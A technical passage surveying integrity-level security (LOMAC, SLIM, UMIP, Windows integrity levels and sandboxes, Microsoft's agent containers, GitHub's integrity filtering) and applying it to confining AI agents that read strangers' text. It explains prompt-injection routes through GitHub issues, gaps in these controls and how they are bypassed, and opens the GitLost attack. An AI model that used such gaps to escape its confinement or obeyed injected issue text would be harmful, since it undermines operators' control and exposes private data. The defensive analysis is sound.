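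Fraser's remedy was to treat all the processes in one job as a single subject, so when `ps` falls, `less` falls too. LOMAC gives the pipe no level and lets only members of the job use it. This worked for commands typed into a shell but caused problems for some jobs started by `cron`, the Unix scheduler. A later pre-release gave pipes their own levels as an experiment. Under both schemes, a program that receives low data through a pipe becomes low. A fellow developer had suggested leaving pipes out of the policy, but Fraser thought Unix programs used them too often for that.

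Shared memory was harder for LOMAC to control because a process can map a file into its memory and then change the file with ordinary memory operations. These involve no system call, so LOMAC cannot intercept them. A process that maps a high-integrity file and then reads a low-integrity one can therefore keep changing the first file after LOMAC demotes the process. Fraser listed this among the gaps still open in 2001, along with message queues and other channels between processes. Because these accesses bypassed LOMAC's checks, LOMAC did not fully provide Biba's guarantee.

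### Programs that LOMAC never demotes

Some programs need to do what the policy forbids. When a machine joins a network, a small program (`pump` on the Linux systems of the time) requests network settings from a remote server and writes them into `/etc`. LOMAC cannot distinguish this from an attack in which somebody on the network gets a local process to change a configuration file. Similarly, the logging program `syslogd` copies messages from low-integrity processes into the high-integrity system log.

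LOMAC therefore has a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes. Besides `pump` and `syslogd`, the list includes `sshd`, which lets administrators log in over the network. Without that exception, any login program would fall to low on receiving its first message and could start only low shells, so nobody could administer the machine remotely. The list also includes `lup`, which copies low files into the high part so that an administrator can install a downloaded update, presumably after checking it. This deliberate, authorised raising of an object's level is an endorsement.

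Being on the list only protects a program from demotion. A trusted program that starts low stays low, so an intruder in the low part gains nothing by running `lup`. The danger is a flaw in a trusted program that is already running high. Like every subject under Biba's ring policy, such a program can read low data without being demoted, so the system's safety depends on how well the program handles what it reads.

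### What the LOMAC tests found

With LOMAC loaded, compiling the Linux kernel took 278.05 seconds instead of 269.61, a slowdown of 3.1%. Any difference in a web server's performance was within measurement noise. In tests of single operations, starting programs slowed by 16.4%, sending data through pipes by 11.0%, and copying files by 2.8% to 9.5%, depending on chunk size. Fraser had not yet optimised the code, which could compare a file's name with all 25 rules each time a process opened the file.

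The evidence on compatibility is thin. There was no formal usability study, but Fraser reports one anecdote. The chief scientist of NAI Labs ran LOMAC on his own workstation until a serious bug forced him to switch it off. On 31 January 2001 Fraser fixed the bug, reinstalled LOMAC on the machine and forgot to tell him. The chief scientist, a very experienced user, did not notice LOMAC was running until Fraser mentioned it eleven days later, but he had used the workstation only lightly in that time.

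LOMAC could go unnoticed partly because it protected so little of what users cared about. An earlier version had three levels, with most users' files in the middle, protected from programs that read from the outside network. Users had to run one text editor for middle-level files and another for the lowest-level ones, and remember which was which. Fraser left the three-level scheme out of the 2001 version.

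### Taking back access that a process already has

FreeBSD 5.0 included its own version of LOMAC as an optional module. The module's manual, *mac_lomac* (2002), describes grades from 0 to 65,535 instead of two levels. Each process has a current grade and a range within which it may move. If it reads a file below its current grade, that grade and the top of the range fall to the file's grade, and so does the bottom if it was higher. The administrator can have the module take back shared memory mappings when a process's grade falls, which deals with one of LOMAC's gaps.

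In FreeBSD, a program file can carry an auxiliary label, a second grade that a process adopts when it runs the program, if that grade is within the process's range. A program can start at a low grade and rise again later, which relaxes the rule that levels only fall. The range has to be set with care because, according to the manual, FreeBSD compares a file's grade with the process's current grade for reading, but with the top of its range for writing. A process at grade 5 with a range of 5 to 10 can therefore read a grade-5 file without its own grade falling and still write to a grade-10 file. Whoever assigns such a range is trusting the program to handle grade-5 data safely. FreeBSD also has an `equal` label that exempts a process or file from the rules altogether.

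Engineers at IBM went further with SLIM, the Simple Linux Integrity Module, which they offered to the Linux kernel's developers in 2006. It had three integrity levels, called SYSTEM, USER and UNTRUSTED. When a process dropped to a lower level, SLIM revoked the process's write access to any open files now above its level and made its shared mappings of those files read-only.

Reviewers on the kernel's mailing list found ways around this. A process can contain several threads, which are streams of execution that share memory. Suppose one thread asks to write a buffer to a USER file. The kernel approves the request, but the device is busy, so the write waits. A second thread then reads an UNTRUSTED file into the same buffer. SLIM lowers the process's level and removes its write permission, but the waiting write has already passed its check, so the untrusted data goes into the USER file. The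 reviewers' own examples used secrets, which SLIM also tried to protect, but the flaw is the same. One reviewer argued that real revocation had to extend into the device drivers and finish there before the level changed.

The IBM team accepted that its revocation of access was unsafe. One of the engineers proposed the simpler rule of refusing any read that would both lower a process's level and revoke access it already had. He expected this to block few reads, because most processes whose level dropped in practice had no access that would need revoking.

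### Exceptions for each program

Li, Mao and Chen (2007) of Purdue University tried to make the exceptions less dangerous in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*. Their model, UMIP, gives each process one bit, high or low, which a new process inherits from its parent. A high process becomes low when it receives network traffic, takes data from a low process or reads a file that may be contaminated.

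The program `insmod`, which loads new code into the kernel, shows why a process's ancestry matters. An administrator at the keyboard may legitimately run it as root. An intruder who has broken into a file-transfer server may run it as root too, and make the same request. A rule that looks only at the program and the user can't distinguish the two cases. Ancestry can distinguish them, because the intruder's `insmod` descends from a process that read from the network.

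LOMAC's trusted programs could read anything without dropping to a lower level. UMIP instead has separate exemptions for reading network traffic, receiving data from low processes, and reading low files. `sshd` has only the network exemption, so it still drops if it reads a contaminated file. Other programs drop but keep a few listed rights. For example, the file-transfer server may read the password file while low, because it has to check passwords. If an attacker makes the server start a shell, the shell doesn't inherit that right, but code injected into the server can still use it.

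UMIP also tracks a file's importance separately from the quality of its contents, which Biba's single level can't do. It determines importance from existing Linux permissions, treating a file as protected unless everyone may write to it. To track quality, it uses an otherwise unused permission bit to mark protected files that a low process has changed. A system log can then be both protected and contaminated, so an intruder can't edit it, and a process that reads it drops to the low level.

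The Purdue group ran UMIP for several months on a server that provided its web, file-sharing and version-control services. The published sample policy has entries for 17 programs. Four of them keep their level: `sshd`, the software updater `yum`, the editor `vim` and the file viewer `cat`. The other 13 have extra rights while at the low level. The group also gave a simulated attacker a root shell over the network. The attacker tried to install two known rootkits (tools for keeping hidden control of a machine), steal the password file and alter a user's web pages. UMIP blocked every attempt. Without UMIP, the rootkit installations and password theft succeeded, but the group reported no baseline for the web-page test. UMIP reduced overall performance on a standard benchmark by about 3%, though single read and write calls took 18% and 16% longer.

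These attacks came through a process with no exceptions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when somebody attacks an excepted program. A malicious file that exploits a bug in `vim` would take over a high-integrity process. Li and colleagues admit that UMIP treats programs as black boxes and provides no grounds for trusting them.

Most of the same group later replaced each process's single bit with a list of everyone who may have influenced the process, with the network as one entry (Mao, Li and colleagues, *Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control*, 2008). The process may open a file only if everyone on the list may. An administrator can therefore see who could have corrupted a process, not just whether anyone could, but the model still needs exceptions for particular programs.

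### Refusing the read instead of the write

The Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University built a Linux module with a rule close to the one the SLIM engineer had proposed. The module, described in *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, blocks a process from opening a lower-integrity file if the resulting drop in the process's level would take away access it is already using. The module tracks the actual flow of data between processes, whereas LOMAC relied on job membership, so it also covers sockets, the channels that programs use to exchange data locally or over a network.

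SRFD stops the script that rebuilds `/etc/hosts` at step 3, when it tries to open Ana's list. Most programs can handle a failed open. The script might report the error and carry on with its other sources, and it still has permission to finish the file. If it had read Ana's list first, it would have dropped to low immediately, and SRFD would have stopped it from opening `/etc/hosts`, before it had erased anything.

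SRFD behaves like strict integrity when lowering a process's level would revoke access it already has, and like the low-watermark policy the rest of the time. It blocks some reads so that programs fail cleanly. The script still can't copy a low list into a high file, whatever the order of its steps, so an administrator who wants Ana's entries in the file needs an exception or an endorsement. Sze and colleagues report an overhead of "a few percentage points" and compatibility with existing applications. They also argue that, among policies that keep the integrity guarantee intact, theirs gives the best possible combination of functionality and compatibility.

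Sze's dissertation (2016) describes a system for installing software safely. It can commit an installation or roll it back, and he tested it on more than 20,000 Ubuntu packages. Rollback suits programs whose work only makes sense when complete, because if the system refuses an operation partway through, it can undo the changes already made.

### Falling levels, growing exceptions and few users

The IBM engineers found that processes on a machine running SLIM settled into a roughly equal mix of the three levels, even though a process's level can only fall. Web browsers and mail programs went straight to UNTRUSTED. Shells drifted downwards over time, and users replaced them by opening new ones. Mao and colleagues compare the system to a tree whose dead leaves never revive but whose root keeps growing new ones. The process that starts all the others stays high, so it can always start more high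 processes.

The printing service and IBM's Notes malfunctioned when their level dropped after much of their startup was done, so the engineers started both as UNTRUSTED. This is the easiest fix for self-revocation, and it works for any program that is certain to read untrusted data and can do its job without high rights.

Programs that must read untrusted data and also need high privileges ended up on exception lists. Different groups built these systems years apart, but their lists are similar.

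| Job | LOMAC | SLIM | UMIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login | `sshd` | `sshd`, `login` | `sshd` |
| Network settings | `pump` | `dhclient` | `iptables`, with extra rights while low |
| Installing software | `lup` | `yum` | `yum` |
| System log | `syslogd` | No exception | `syslogd`, with extra rights while low |
| Mail delivery | No exception | `postfix` | `sendmail` and `procmail`, with extra rights while low |
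| Desktop display | No exception | `Xorg` | The display server, if the administrator chooses |

SLIM had nine such programs on its developer's machine, including two that could raise other processes' trust. Numbers this small make it possible to examine each program closely, which is a great improvement on having to trust every program that reads from the network. But an attacker would choose these same programs, and they work best as exceptions when their input has a narrow format. `pump` expects a few addresses, which a programmer can check. A triage agent that corrects documentation because of a stranger's bug report does the same kind of job as `pump`, but its input is free text.

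Few people used these systems. Fraser blamed the failure of earlier projects on how much they burdened users with incompatible software, extra administration and disrupted habits, and he designed LOMAC to avoid all three. Thirteen years later, Sze and colleagues found that mainstream operating systems still had not adopted most advances in information-flow control, which tracks labelled data through a system. FreeBSD administrators who want LOMAC's rules have to compile them into the kernel or load them at start-up. Windows brought integrity levels to a mass market, but its processes keep the same level whatever they read.

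## Integrity levels in Windows

Windows has had integrity levels since Vista (2007), through a feature called Mandatory Integrity Control. It addresses a weakness in the older access rules, which give a program all the rights of the user who runs it. If Ana starts a browser, the browser can change any file that Ana can change, and so can an attacker who takes it over. Integrity levels let Windows give two programs different rights even when Ana runs both. According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, the main purpose was to stop less trustworthy programs from tampering with a user's data and, indirectly, with the system. Microsoft also wanted the feature to work without configuration and to disrupt existing software as little as possible.

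### Tokens, labels and the medium default

When a user logs on, Windows creates an access token that records the user's identity, groups and privileges. Windows attaches this token to the processes the user starts. The token also holds the process's integrity level. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* defines five levels, each with a number.

| Level | Number | What usually runs there |
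|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | 0 | Anonymous logons |
| Low | 4,096 | The few programs designed to run with minimal rights |
| Medium | 8,192 | Almost all applications |
| High | 12,288 | Programs that an administrator runs with full rights |
| System | 16,384 | Windows services |

The gaps leave room for levels in between. Accessibility programs that have to control other programs' windows run at a level 16 above medium, so medium programs can't tamper with them.

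An administrator gets two tokens at logon, one with medium integrity and one with high. Almost all of the administrator's programs run with the medium token. Windows uses the high one only after the administrator agrees to a User Account Control prompt.

Files, processes and registry keys (entries in Windows' database of settings) can carry a mandatory label, which contains a level and a set of flags. Most files have no label, and Windows treats them as medium. This default let Microsoft introduce levels without labelling every existing file. Most programs ran at medium and faced no new restrictions, while programs that ran at low were blocked from changing almost every file.

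If a process runs below medium, Windows gives its level to everything it creates. Otherwise a low process could not reopen its own temporary file to add to it. High and system processes create files without a label, which Windows treats as medium. Microsoft chose this because an administrator who switched User Account Control off would run everything at high. If files inherited that level, the administrator's documents would all be labelled high, and a medium word processor could not open them once User Account Control was back on.

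Windows relies mainly on ordinary access lists to protect its own files. Microsoft's *Mandatory integrity control in Windows Vista* explains that operating system files have no label, and that only the trusted installer may write to them. So in practice, Windows mostly has two levels for files, low and medium, much like LOMAC.

### Integrity first, then the access list

When a process tries to open an object, Windows compares their integrity levels before it looks at the object's access list, which states what each user may do. If the process's level is lower than the object's, Windows rules out any rights that the label's flags forbid. It then checks the remaining rights against the access list. A request has to pass both checks, and administrators have no setting to turn off the integrity check.

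Suppose Ana's browser runs at low integrity and tries to change her thesis. The access list gives Ana full control, but the thesis has no label, so it counts as medium and Windows blocks the change. If the browser only tries to read the thesis, Windows allows it.

Three flags determine what a lower process may not do.

| Flag | What it forbids a lower process to do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
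| No-write-up | Change the object | Every object, by default |
| No-read-up | Read the object | Processes, whose memory it protects |
| No-execute-up | Launch a software component or connect to it | Components built with COM, a Windows framework that lets programs use one another's services |

No-read-up is a confidentiality rule. Biba lets a low subject read high objects, since good data can't corrupt it. Windows forbids this for process memory because a high process may hold passwords or encryption keys there. Windows doesn't set the no-read-up flag on files by default, so Ana's low-integrity browser can read her thesis.

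Integrity levels also don't stop a low process from terminating a higher one. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* lists termination among the rights that a lower process keeps, though the access list can still deny it. LOMAC was stricter and did not let low processes send signals to high ones.

### What Windows leaves out of Biba's model

A medium process in Windows may read a low file and stays at medium afterwards. Strict integrity would forbid the read, and the low-watermark policy would demote the process to low. Windows comes closest to Biba's ring policy, because its levels are fixed and it restricts writing up but not reading, although Microsoft denies trying to implement any of the earlier models.

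Like the ring policy, Microsoft's design relies on programs to handle bad input safely. Microsoft assumes that programs that read untrusted data either run at a lower level or verify the data before using it, but Windows does not enforce this.

Microsoft considered demotion and saw two difficulties. A high process may have many files open when it reads a low one. Closing them all would badly disrupt the program, which is the problem Fraser and the IBM engineers struggled with on Linux. If they stay open, other low processes may be able to take control of the demoted process and use it to reach the high files.

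Windows enforces only part of Biba's invocation rule. COM stops a program from connecting to a running component at a higher integrity level unless the component's developer permits it. But most other channels between processes and services, including remote procedure calls, do not check integrity levels. Microsoft therefore warns service developers to check requests from low-integrity programs with particular care.

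Starting a program is more restricted than calling a service. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* says that a new process gets the user's level, or low if the program file is low. The Vista post on unlabelled system files says that Microsoft had dropped a rule of this kind, but the design paper describes it as a default. In the design paper, a new process gets the lower of its parent's level and the program file's level. Of the terms in the launch formula for event-started runs, this minimum covers the instructions and, roughly, whoever started the run. It omits the payload, so a document that the program is about to open doesn't affect the level.

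Endorsement is easier in Windows than in Biba's model. Any process may set an object's label to its own level or below if the access list lets it change the object's owner. A medium program can therefore relabel a low file as medium. Raising a label above the program's own level requires a special privilege, which no account has by default.

### From a web page to an administrator's program

An attack can move from low to high integrity without any process writing to an object above its level. Suppose Ana has an administrator account and a browser running at low integrity.

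1. The browser downloads a document from an attacker's page into its temporary folder. Windows labels the document low.
2. Ana opens the document in her word processor, which runs at medium. Windows allows the read and leaves the word processor at medium.
3. The document exploits a bug in the word processor. The attacker's code now runs at medium, so it can change Ana's files and her personal settings in the registry.
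4. Ana later runs a program at high. It reads one of those settings, which tells it where to find an add-on, and loads the attacker's file.

Strict integrity would have blocked the read at step 2. The low-watermark policy would have lowered the word processor's integrity level to low, so the attacker's code could not have changed her settings. Windows applies neither policy. Microsoft acknowledges that high-integrity programs commonly read settings and files that medium-integrity programs can change. It advises developers to keep such settings in a part of the registry that only administrators can modify, and to check input files before processing them.

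If the attacker had sent a program instead of a document, and Ana had run it straight from the temporary folder, the file's low label would have kept the new process at low integrity. Windows treats running a file differently from reading it, which works tolerably well for word processors because they aren't supposed to follow instructions in a document. A language model may follow instructions in any text it reads, so for an agent the payload needs the same treatment as a program file.

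### Protected Mode and its broker

Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, introduced with Vista, is the best-known early use of the low integrity level. Microsoft assumed that attackers would take over the browser and tried to limit what they could do next. The browser's developers had to split it into two processes to make it work at the low level.

When the user clicks the browser's icon, Windows starts a medium-integrity process called a broker, which carries out certain operations for a less trusted process. The broker checks the web address against the user's security settings and then starts a low-integrity process, which fetches and displays the page and runs any browser extensions. The low-integrity process can write only to places with a low label, such as the folder `AppData\LocalLow`. The broker handles jobs that need more rights, such as changing the browser's settings or saving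 a file where the user wants it.

Protected Mode does little to prevent data theft. The low-integrity process can read the user's files because people want to upload photographs. It can also connect to other network services as that user. An attacker who controls it can therefore copy Ana's thesis and send it away, but can't alter the original. Similarly, an agent with only a no-write-up rule couldn't damage a private repository but could still disclose its code.

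The broker can also undo the protection of labels. If Ana uses the "Save as" dialog to put a download in her Documents folder, the medium broker saves it. A new file that a medium process creates there has no label, so Windows treats it as medium even though its contents came from the attacker's page. In effect, the broker has endorsed the file based only on Ana's choice of folder. Microsoft has a separate safeguard for downloads, the Mark of the Web, which is supposed to keep active content from gaining privileges when someone opens it locally.

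Trusted sites create another risk. If the user's settings class an address as trusted, the broker opens it in a medium-integrity browser process. An attacker who controls the low-integrity process could try to get his own page treated as trusted. If he succeeded, the bug he used to take over the low-integrity process would probably work again in the medium-integrity one.

A broker, like Biba's gates in Multics, is safest when it accepts only requests it can fully check. The triage agent's broker might accept an issue number and one of six permitted labels, then apply that label to the issue.

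### Messages between windows

A low-integrity browser shares the screen with medium- and high-integrity programs, and Windows programs can control one another by sending messages to their windows, for example to change the text in a box. Before Vista, Windows didn't check which program sent a message, so a program with few privileges could use messages to attack one with more.

Since Vista, Windows has blocked most messages from a lower-integrity process to a higher-integrity one. It generally allows messages that read data, such as a request for the text in a window, and blocks those that write data. It also stops lower processes from inserting code into higher ones.

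When Windows blocks a message, it reports success to the sender. This avoids giving old programs an error they might not handle, but it would be a bad convention for agents, because an agent that operated other programs by sending them messages could report a job as finished when Windows had discarded its commands.

The isolation is incomplete. Programs at all levels share the clipboard, and a low-integrity program can draw over a high-integrity program's window, which could mislead users about what they are clicking. Accessibility programs need an exemption because they control other programs on the user's behalf. To get one, a program must have a verifiable digital signature and, by default, be in a folder that only administrators can change.

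### Browser sandboxes and AppContainers

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, takes the split between broker and low process further. According to Chromium's *Sandbox*, the main browser process acts as the broker and runs at medium, the graphics process runs at low, and the processes that display web pages run at untrusted, the lowest level. Chromium's developers assume that a process displaying web pages is running malicious code almost from the moment it starts.

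Such a process can open almost nothing itself. It either receives files that the broker has already opened or requests that the broker make a system call for it. The broker checks the call against a list of rules, such as one that permits reading files with certain names in a certain folder. The rules are fixed before the process starts, so a web page can't add to them. An agent's harness could likewise fix the permitted tool calls before the model receives the payload.

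Integrity levels are a secondary protection in this sandbox. Chromium also removes the privileges from the process's token, runs the process on a separate invisible desktop and restricts it with a "job object", which limits what a group of processes may do. The developers call the integrity level "a bit redundant" with these measures but keep it as an extra layer because it has no visible effect on performance.

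Chromium also uses a Windows 10 option that comes closer to no-read-down. A process with this option cannot load program code from files with a low label. It can still read those files as data, so the option would not have protected Ana's word processor.

The low level's biggest gap is that its processes can read most of the user's files. Microsoft's later sandbox, the AppContainer, fixes this by letting a process read only what its developer has allowed. Microsoft's *Application isolation* says that processes in app containers run at low integrity but are also subject to a stricter access check. Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer* explains that existing access lists refuse these processes by default, so someone has to grant access to each resource explicitly. Developers can also give a container named capabilities, such as access to the internet.

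Stricter rules were harder to introduce in an old program than in a new one. Internet Explorer's AppContainer mode remained optional because older ActiveX controls, a type of browser add-on, did not work in it. Microsoft Edge never supported ActiveX, and by 2017 the whole browser ran in AppContainers, with separate ones for internet pages, pages from a company's own network, extensions and Flash (Microsoft, 2017). In 2023 Microsoft began offering similar isolation for ordinary desktop programs (*Public preview improve Win32 app security via app isolation*, 2023).

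Fixed levels with a write rule could spread this widely because most Windows programs and their files stayed at medium, and the programs never had to change. Only programs that dealt with hostile input had to be redesigned, and their developers had good reason to do the work. An organisation adopting agents can similarly leave its other software alone and put the agents that read strangers' text at a low level from the start.

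### Which protections Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, last revised in May 2026, list security boundaries and "defense-in-depth" features separately. Microsoft intends to fix serious vulnerabilities in security boundaries, but may or may not fix those in defense-in-depth features.

| Protection | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|
| AppContainer sandbox | Boundary |
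| Separation between processes | Boundary |
| Separation between users | Boundary |
| Separation between logon sessions | Boundary |
| Virtual machines | Boundary |
| User Account Control | Defence in depth, with no promise of repair |
| Mark of the Web | Defence in depth, with no promise of repair |

Integrity levels appear on neither list, and Microsoft states that a component is not a boundary unless the criteria name it. Chromium's developers likewise say that levels are not a security boundary in the strict sense. The criteria still cover some failures of integrity levels indirectly. For instance, a low-integrity process that could tamper with another process's memory might violate the process boundary. But an operator has no general promise that Microsoft will fix a way around the low level unless the process also runs inside an AppContainer.

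### Isolation for AI agents in 2026

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that confines agents and the code they generate. Developers list the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. As announced in June, MXC has two main forms of isolation on Windows. Process isolation confines code within the user's own environment and suits coding agents, which have to respond quickly. Session isolation gives the agent its own user account and logon session, separate from the user's desktop and clipboard.

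Process isolation uses integrity levels. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* documents the experimental Windows function that starts a confined process. The developer's specification includes a field for the integrity level, but the process always runs at low if the developer also requests an AppContainer. Without an AppContainer, the developer may choose any level from untrusted to high that is not above the level of the program making the request. That limit matches Biba's invocation rule.

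Holmwood, who read MXC's source code soon after its release, reports in *MXC Internals* (2026) that MXC uses this function where Windows provides it and otherwise builds an AppContainer itself. The container determines most of what the process can do. The file and network restrictions require it, and running in it gives the process its low integrity level.

Microsoft doesn't document an integrity level for session isolation. The protection comes from the separate account, because Windows normally keeps one user's private files from another. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) had already described a standard account for agents. Standard accounts ordinarily run programs at medium integrity, so an agent may well run at medium too. However, Holmwood found that a closed part of Windows chooses the agent's token and that the token's exact rights were undocumented. Microsoft's *Experimental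 Agentic Features* describes an earlier preview in which agents also worked in a separate session, with access to particular folders.

Session isolation also has a broker, which shares the user's folders with the agent's account. MXC's developers found a serious fault in it. When the broker granted access to a folder, it also granted access to everything inside, so a request to share the whole drive could have exposed nearly all of it. Holmwood quotes the developers' stopgap, a filter that discards requests for drive roots, the Windows folder and similar locations. The filter compares names, so it misses some alternative spellings and links that lead to the same places. The developers wrote that the proper fix belonged in Windows.

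In June Microsoft warned that some of MXC's policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat its profiles as security boundaries. MXC became generally available in October. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes, reports that the developers removed the warning the day before the first stable release. The notes still describe MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not a defence against a determined attacker. Microsoft lists the AppContainer as a security boundary, but even a sound container can't make up for a policy that grants too much access.

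*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the October announcement, gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the production server's configuration, but may not change that configuration. This has the same effect as no-write-up, but the developer lists folders instead of ranking them.

The protection MXC gives also depends on which parts of the agent the developer confines. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session while its tool calls can run in containers. If a stranger hijacks the model through an issue in that arrangement, the container limits the commands the model runs, but any tool the harness runs itself keeps the user's rights. Developers can avoid this by putting the whole agent in a container, which MXC also allows.

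Each sandbox for an event-started run should also have its own name, because two sandboxes with the same name share an AppContainer profile, including its file and network permissions. If an operator used the same name for a maintainer's run and a stranger's run, the stranger's run could have access meant only for the maintainer's.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't tie an agent's integrity level to who wrote its payload. A process in an AppContainer runs at low integrity whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote the issue, and reading the issue doesn't change what the process may do. If the triage agent's read-write list includes the project's code, a stranger's issue can lead the agent to alter that code. The operator can leave the code off the list and have a separate, more trusted process make approved changes, which is also the idea behind GitHub's separate write jobs.

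## Filtering what an agent may read: GitHub's integrity levels

GitHub ranks the text an agent reads by who wrote it, which Microsoft's containers don't do. The ranking is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. A maintainer describes a job in plain English in a text file, which a compiler turns into an ordinary Actions workflow. GitHub (2026) moved the tool into public preview in June and listed issue triage first among its uses.

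Each workflow can set a minimum integrity level, and GitHub's software removes anything below it from the results of the agent's GitHub tools. GitHub calls this integrity filtering, and it is a form of Biba's no-read-down rule. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced that `min-integrity`, the setting that controls the filtering, replaced a simpler switch called `lockdown` on March 19, 2026.

### Levels from author and merge status

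GitHub already records each person's "author association", their standing in a repository, such as owner, member or past contributor. Integrity filtering uses both this standing and whether maintainers have merged the content into the project. GitHub's reference page defines five levels, and the top four correspond to the levels in the triage example.

| Level | What has this level | Triage example |
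|---|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them | 3 |
| `approved` | Anything by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a public repository's own branches; everything in a private repository | 2 |
| `unapproved` | Anything else by contributors and first-time contributors | 1 |
| `none` | Anything by people with no earlier connection to the project | 0 |
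| `blocked` | Anything by users on a block list | Below 0 |

Pull requests from a repository's own branches rank as `approved` because only people with write access can create those branches. An outsider has to propose changes from a copy of the repository.

When a maintainer merges an outsider's code, the code rises to `merged` because its level now depends on the review rather than the author. The pull request rises too, including its description, which is riskier because the author can still edit the description after the merge, while a commit can't change. GitHub's published rules have no condition about later edits, so text that an outsider later adds to the description would seem to count as `merged`.

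Maintainers can override these levels. They can list trusted users, whose content rises to `approved`, and blocked users, whose content the agent can't see whatever the minimum. They can also raise single items with approval labels or emoji reactions. A "refusal" label lowers an issue to `none`, even if a maintainer wrote it, but a workflow whose minimum is `none` can still read the issue.

GitHub sets the minimum to `approved` in public repositories, unless the workflow's author chooses another level, and sets no minimum in private ones. A minimum of `approved` would remove almost nothing in a private repository, since everything there already has that level. Giving everything that level is reasonable if only employees write there. But some companies copy customers' emails into a private repository as issues, and the filter would then treat those emails as if a maintainer had written them.

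GitHub recommends `merged` or `approved` for workflows that review or change code. At `merged`, the agent's tools can return only content that maintainers have accepted. That suits an agent that tidies up existing code, but an agent that reviews pull requests couldn't fetch any that are still open.

### One call to `list_issues`

Suppose the maintainers have a nightly run with the minimum set to `approved`, and the project has three open issues. A maintainer wrote one, a past contributor wrote another and a stranger wrote the third.

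1. The model produces a call to `list_issues`. The call goes to a gateway, which runs in its own container between the agent and its tools.
2. The gateway passes the call to GitHub's tool server, which returns all three issues.
3. A component called a guard, which knows how GitHub's data works, examines the call and the details of the response. It attaches a set of tags to each issue.
4. The reference monitor compares each issue's tags with the tags that the run requires.
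5. The gateway removes the contributor's and the stranger's issues and sends the maintainer's to the model.
6. The gateway logs each removal, with the tool, the author, the author's association, the tags and the reason.

The reference monitor compares sets instead of ranks. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by the company's research group, a run may read an item only if the item's tags include every tag in the run's minimum. This reproduces the ranking if each level carries its own tag and those of the levels below it:

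- the run requires {none, unapproved, approved},
- the maintainer's issue has {none, unapproved, approved}, so it passes,
- the contributor's issue has {none, unapproved}, so it fails,
- the stranger's issue has {none}, so it fails.

A tag can also name a repository, as in `approved:myorg/web-app`. Such tags can serve as Biba's compartments, because trusted status in one project need not apply in another.

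The reference monitor treats the tags as meaningless strings. If GitHub added a source such as Jira, a task tracker, it would need only a new guard, with no change to the monitor. Only the guards determine who deserves trust, so the monitor would not catch a mistake in them.

Strict integrity would give the whole response the level of its lowest issue and refuse the call. GitHub labels each issue separately and returns those that pass, which is much more useful on a busy project. GitHub calls the removal transparent, meaning that the agent just receives a shorter list. A hidden issue can't influence the model even through its title, but the agent may report that the project has one open issue when it has three. Similarly, Windows reports success when it blocks a message between windows. Maintainers can find the missing issues in the log.

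The filter also hides useful text. If a maintainer opens an issue and a stranger replies that the proposed fix fails on older machines, an agent with a minimum of `approved` reads the issue without the warning.

Integrity filtering covers only content from GitHub. GitHub Next describes guards for other sources as future work, so a web page that the agent fetches has no level. There is also a small gap in the steps that run before the agent starts. A proxy filters their requests to GitHub by minimum level and repository but doesn't apply the block list or the refusal labels. If one of these steps saves a blocked collaborator's comment to a file, the agent could read it.

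### How the event's own text reaches the model

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a different route for the payload. One job checks the role of whoever triggered the event, a second job cleans the event's text, and the agent's job then builds the prompt.

By default, the role check lets a run start only if the person who triggered the event has write access or higher. GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices*, an earlier guide, lists `push`, `issues` and `pull_request` as triggers that get this check. The `schedule` trigger skips it, as does `workflow_run`, which fires when another workflow finishes. For `workflow_run`, the compiler instead adds a check that the earlier run belonged to the same repository and did not come from an outsider's copy. An ordinary workflow that runs whenever anyone opens an issue would pass that check, so a stranger could indirectly start an agent by opening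 an issue. A workflow's author can also turn off the role check for every trigger with `roles: all`.

The cleaning step changes the text's form. It disables mentions of other users, turns HTML tags into plain text in parentheses, removes control characters and links to unapproved sites, and cuts off very long texts. This defeats several tricks. For example, a hidden HTML comment becomes visible text in the prompt. But the model still reads the comment's words, and a polite request in plain English to look up a file passes through unchanged, a limit the step shares with Biba's gates.

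The reference page and *Security Architecture* both describe the filter as acting on the results of tool calls, and neither describes a step that checks the triggering item against the workflow's minimum. Two looser descriptions suggest that the triggering item is filtered too. According to the March update, the new levels control "what content can trigger your workflows", and GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, says that GitHub filters untrusted content "before the run starts". The detailed account is more credible because it specifies which component does the filtering and when. An operator should therefore assume that a stranger's issue can enter the prompt of a run whose minimum is `approved`.

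The way the workflow's author wrote the prompt may then determine whether the filter is applied to the issue. If the prompt includes the event's text, the stranger's words reach the model without passing through the gateway. An agent given only the issue's number has to use a tool to fetch the text, which the gateway then removes.

GitHub's role check covers only one of the three terms in the launch formula, the person who triggered the event. With the default settings, this gap rarely matters for newly opened issues, because the person who opens an issue is also its author. It matters when someone other than the author triggers the event, as when a maintainer labels or assigns a stranger's issue.

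The maintenance guide describes an optional setting, `skip-author-associations`, that cancels a run before the agent starts if whoever wrote the issue or comment has a listed association with the repository. In GitHub's example, it keeps a moderation agent from running on maintainers' comments. A workflow that listed outsiders' associations instead would be setting a minimum integrity level for the content that triggers a run.

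### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security published an attack on a workflow in which someone other than the payload's author triggered the event. Levi's *GitLost* describes the workflow, which started when somebody assigned an issue to a person. The workflow read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

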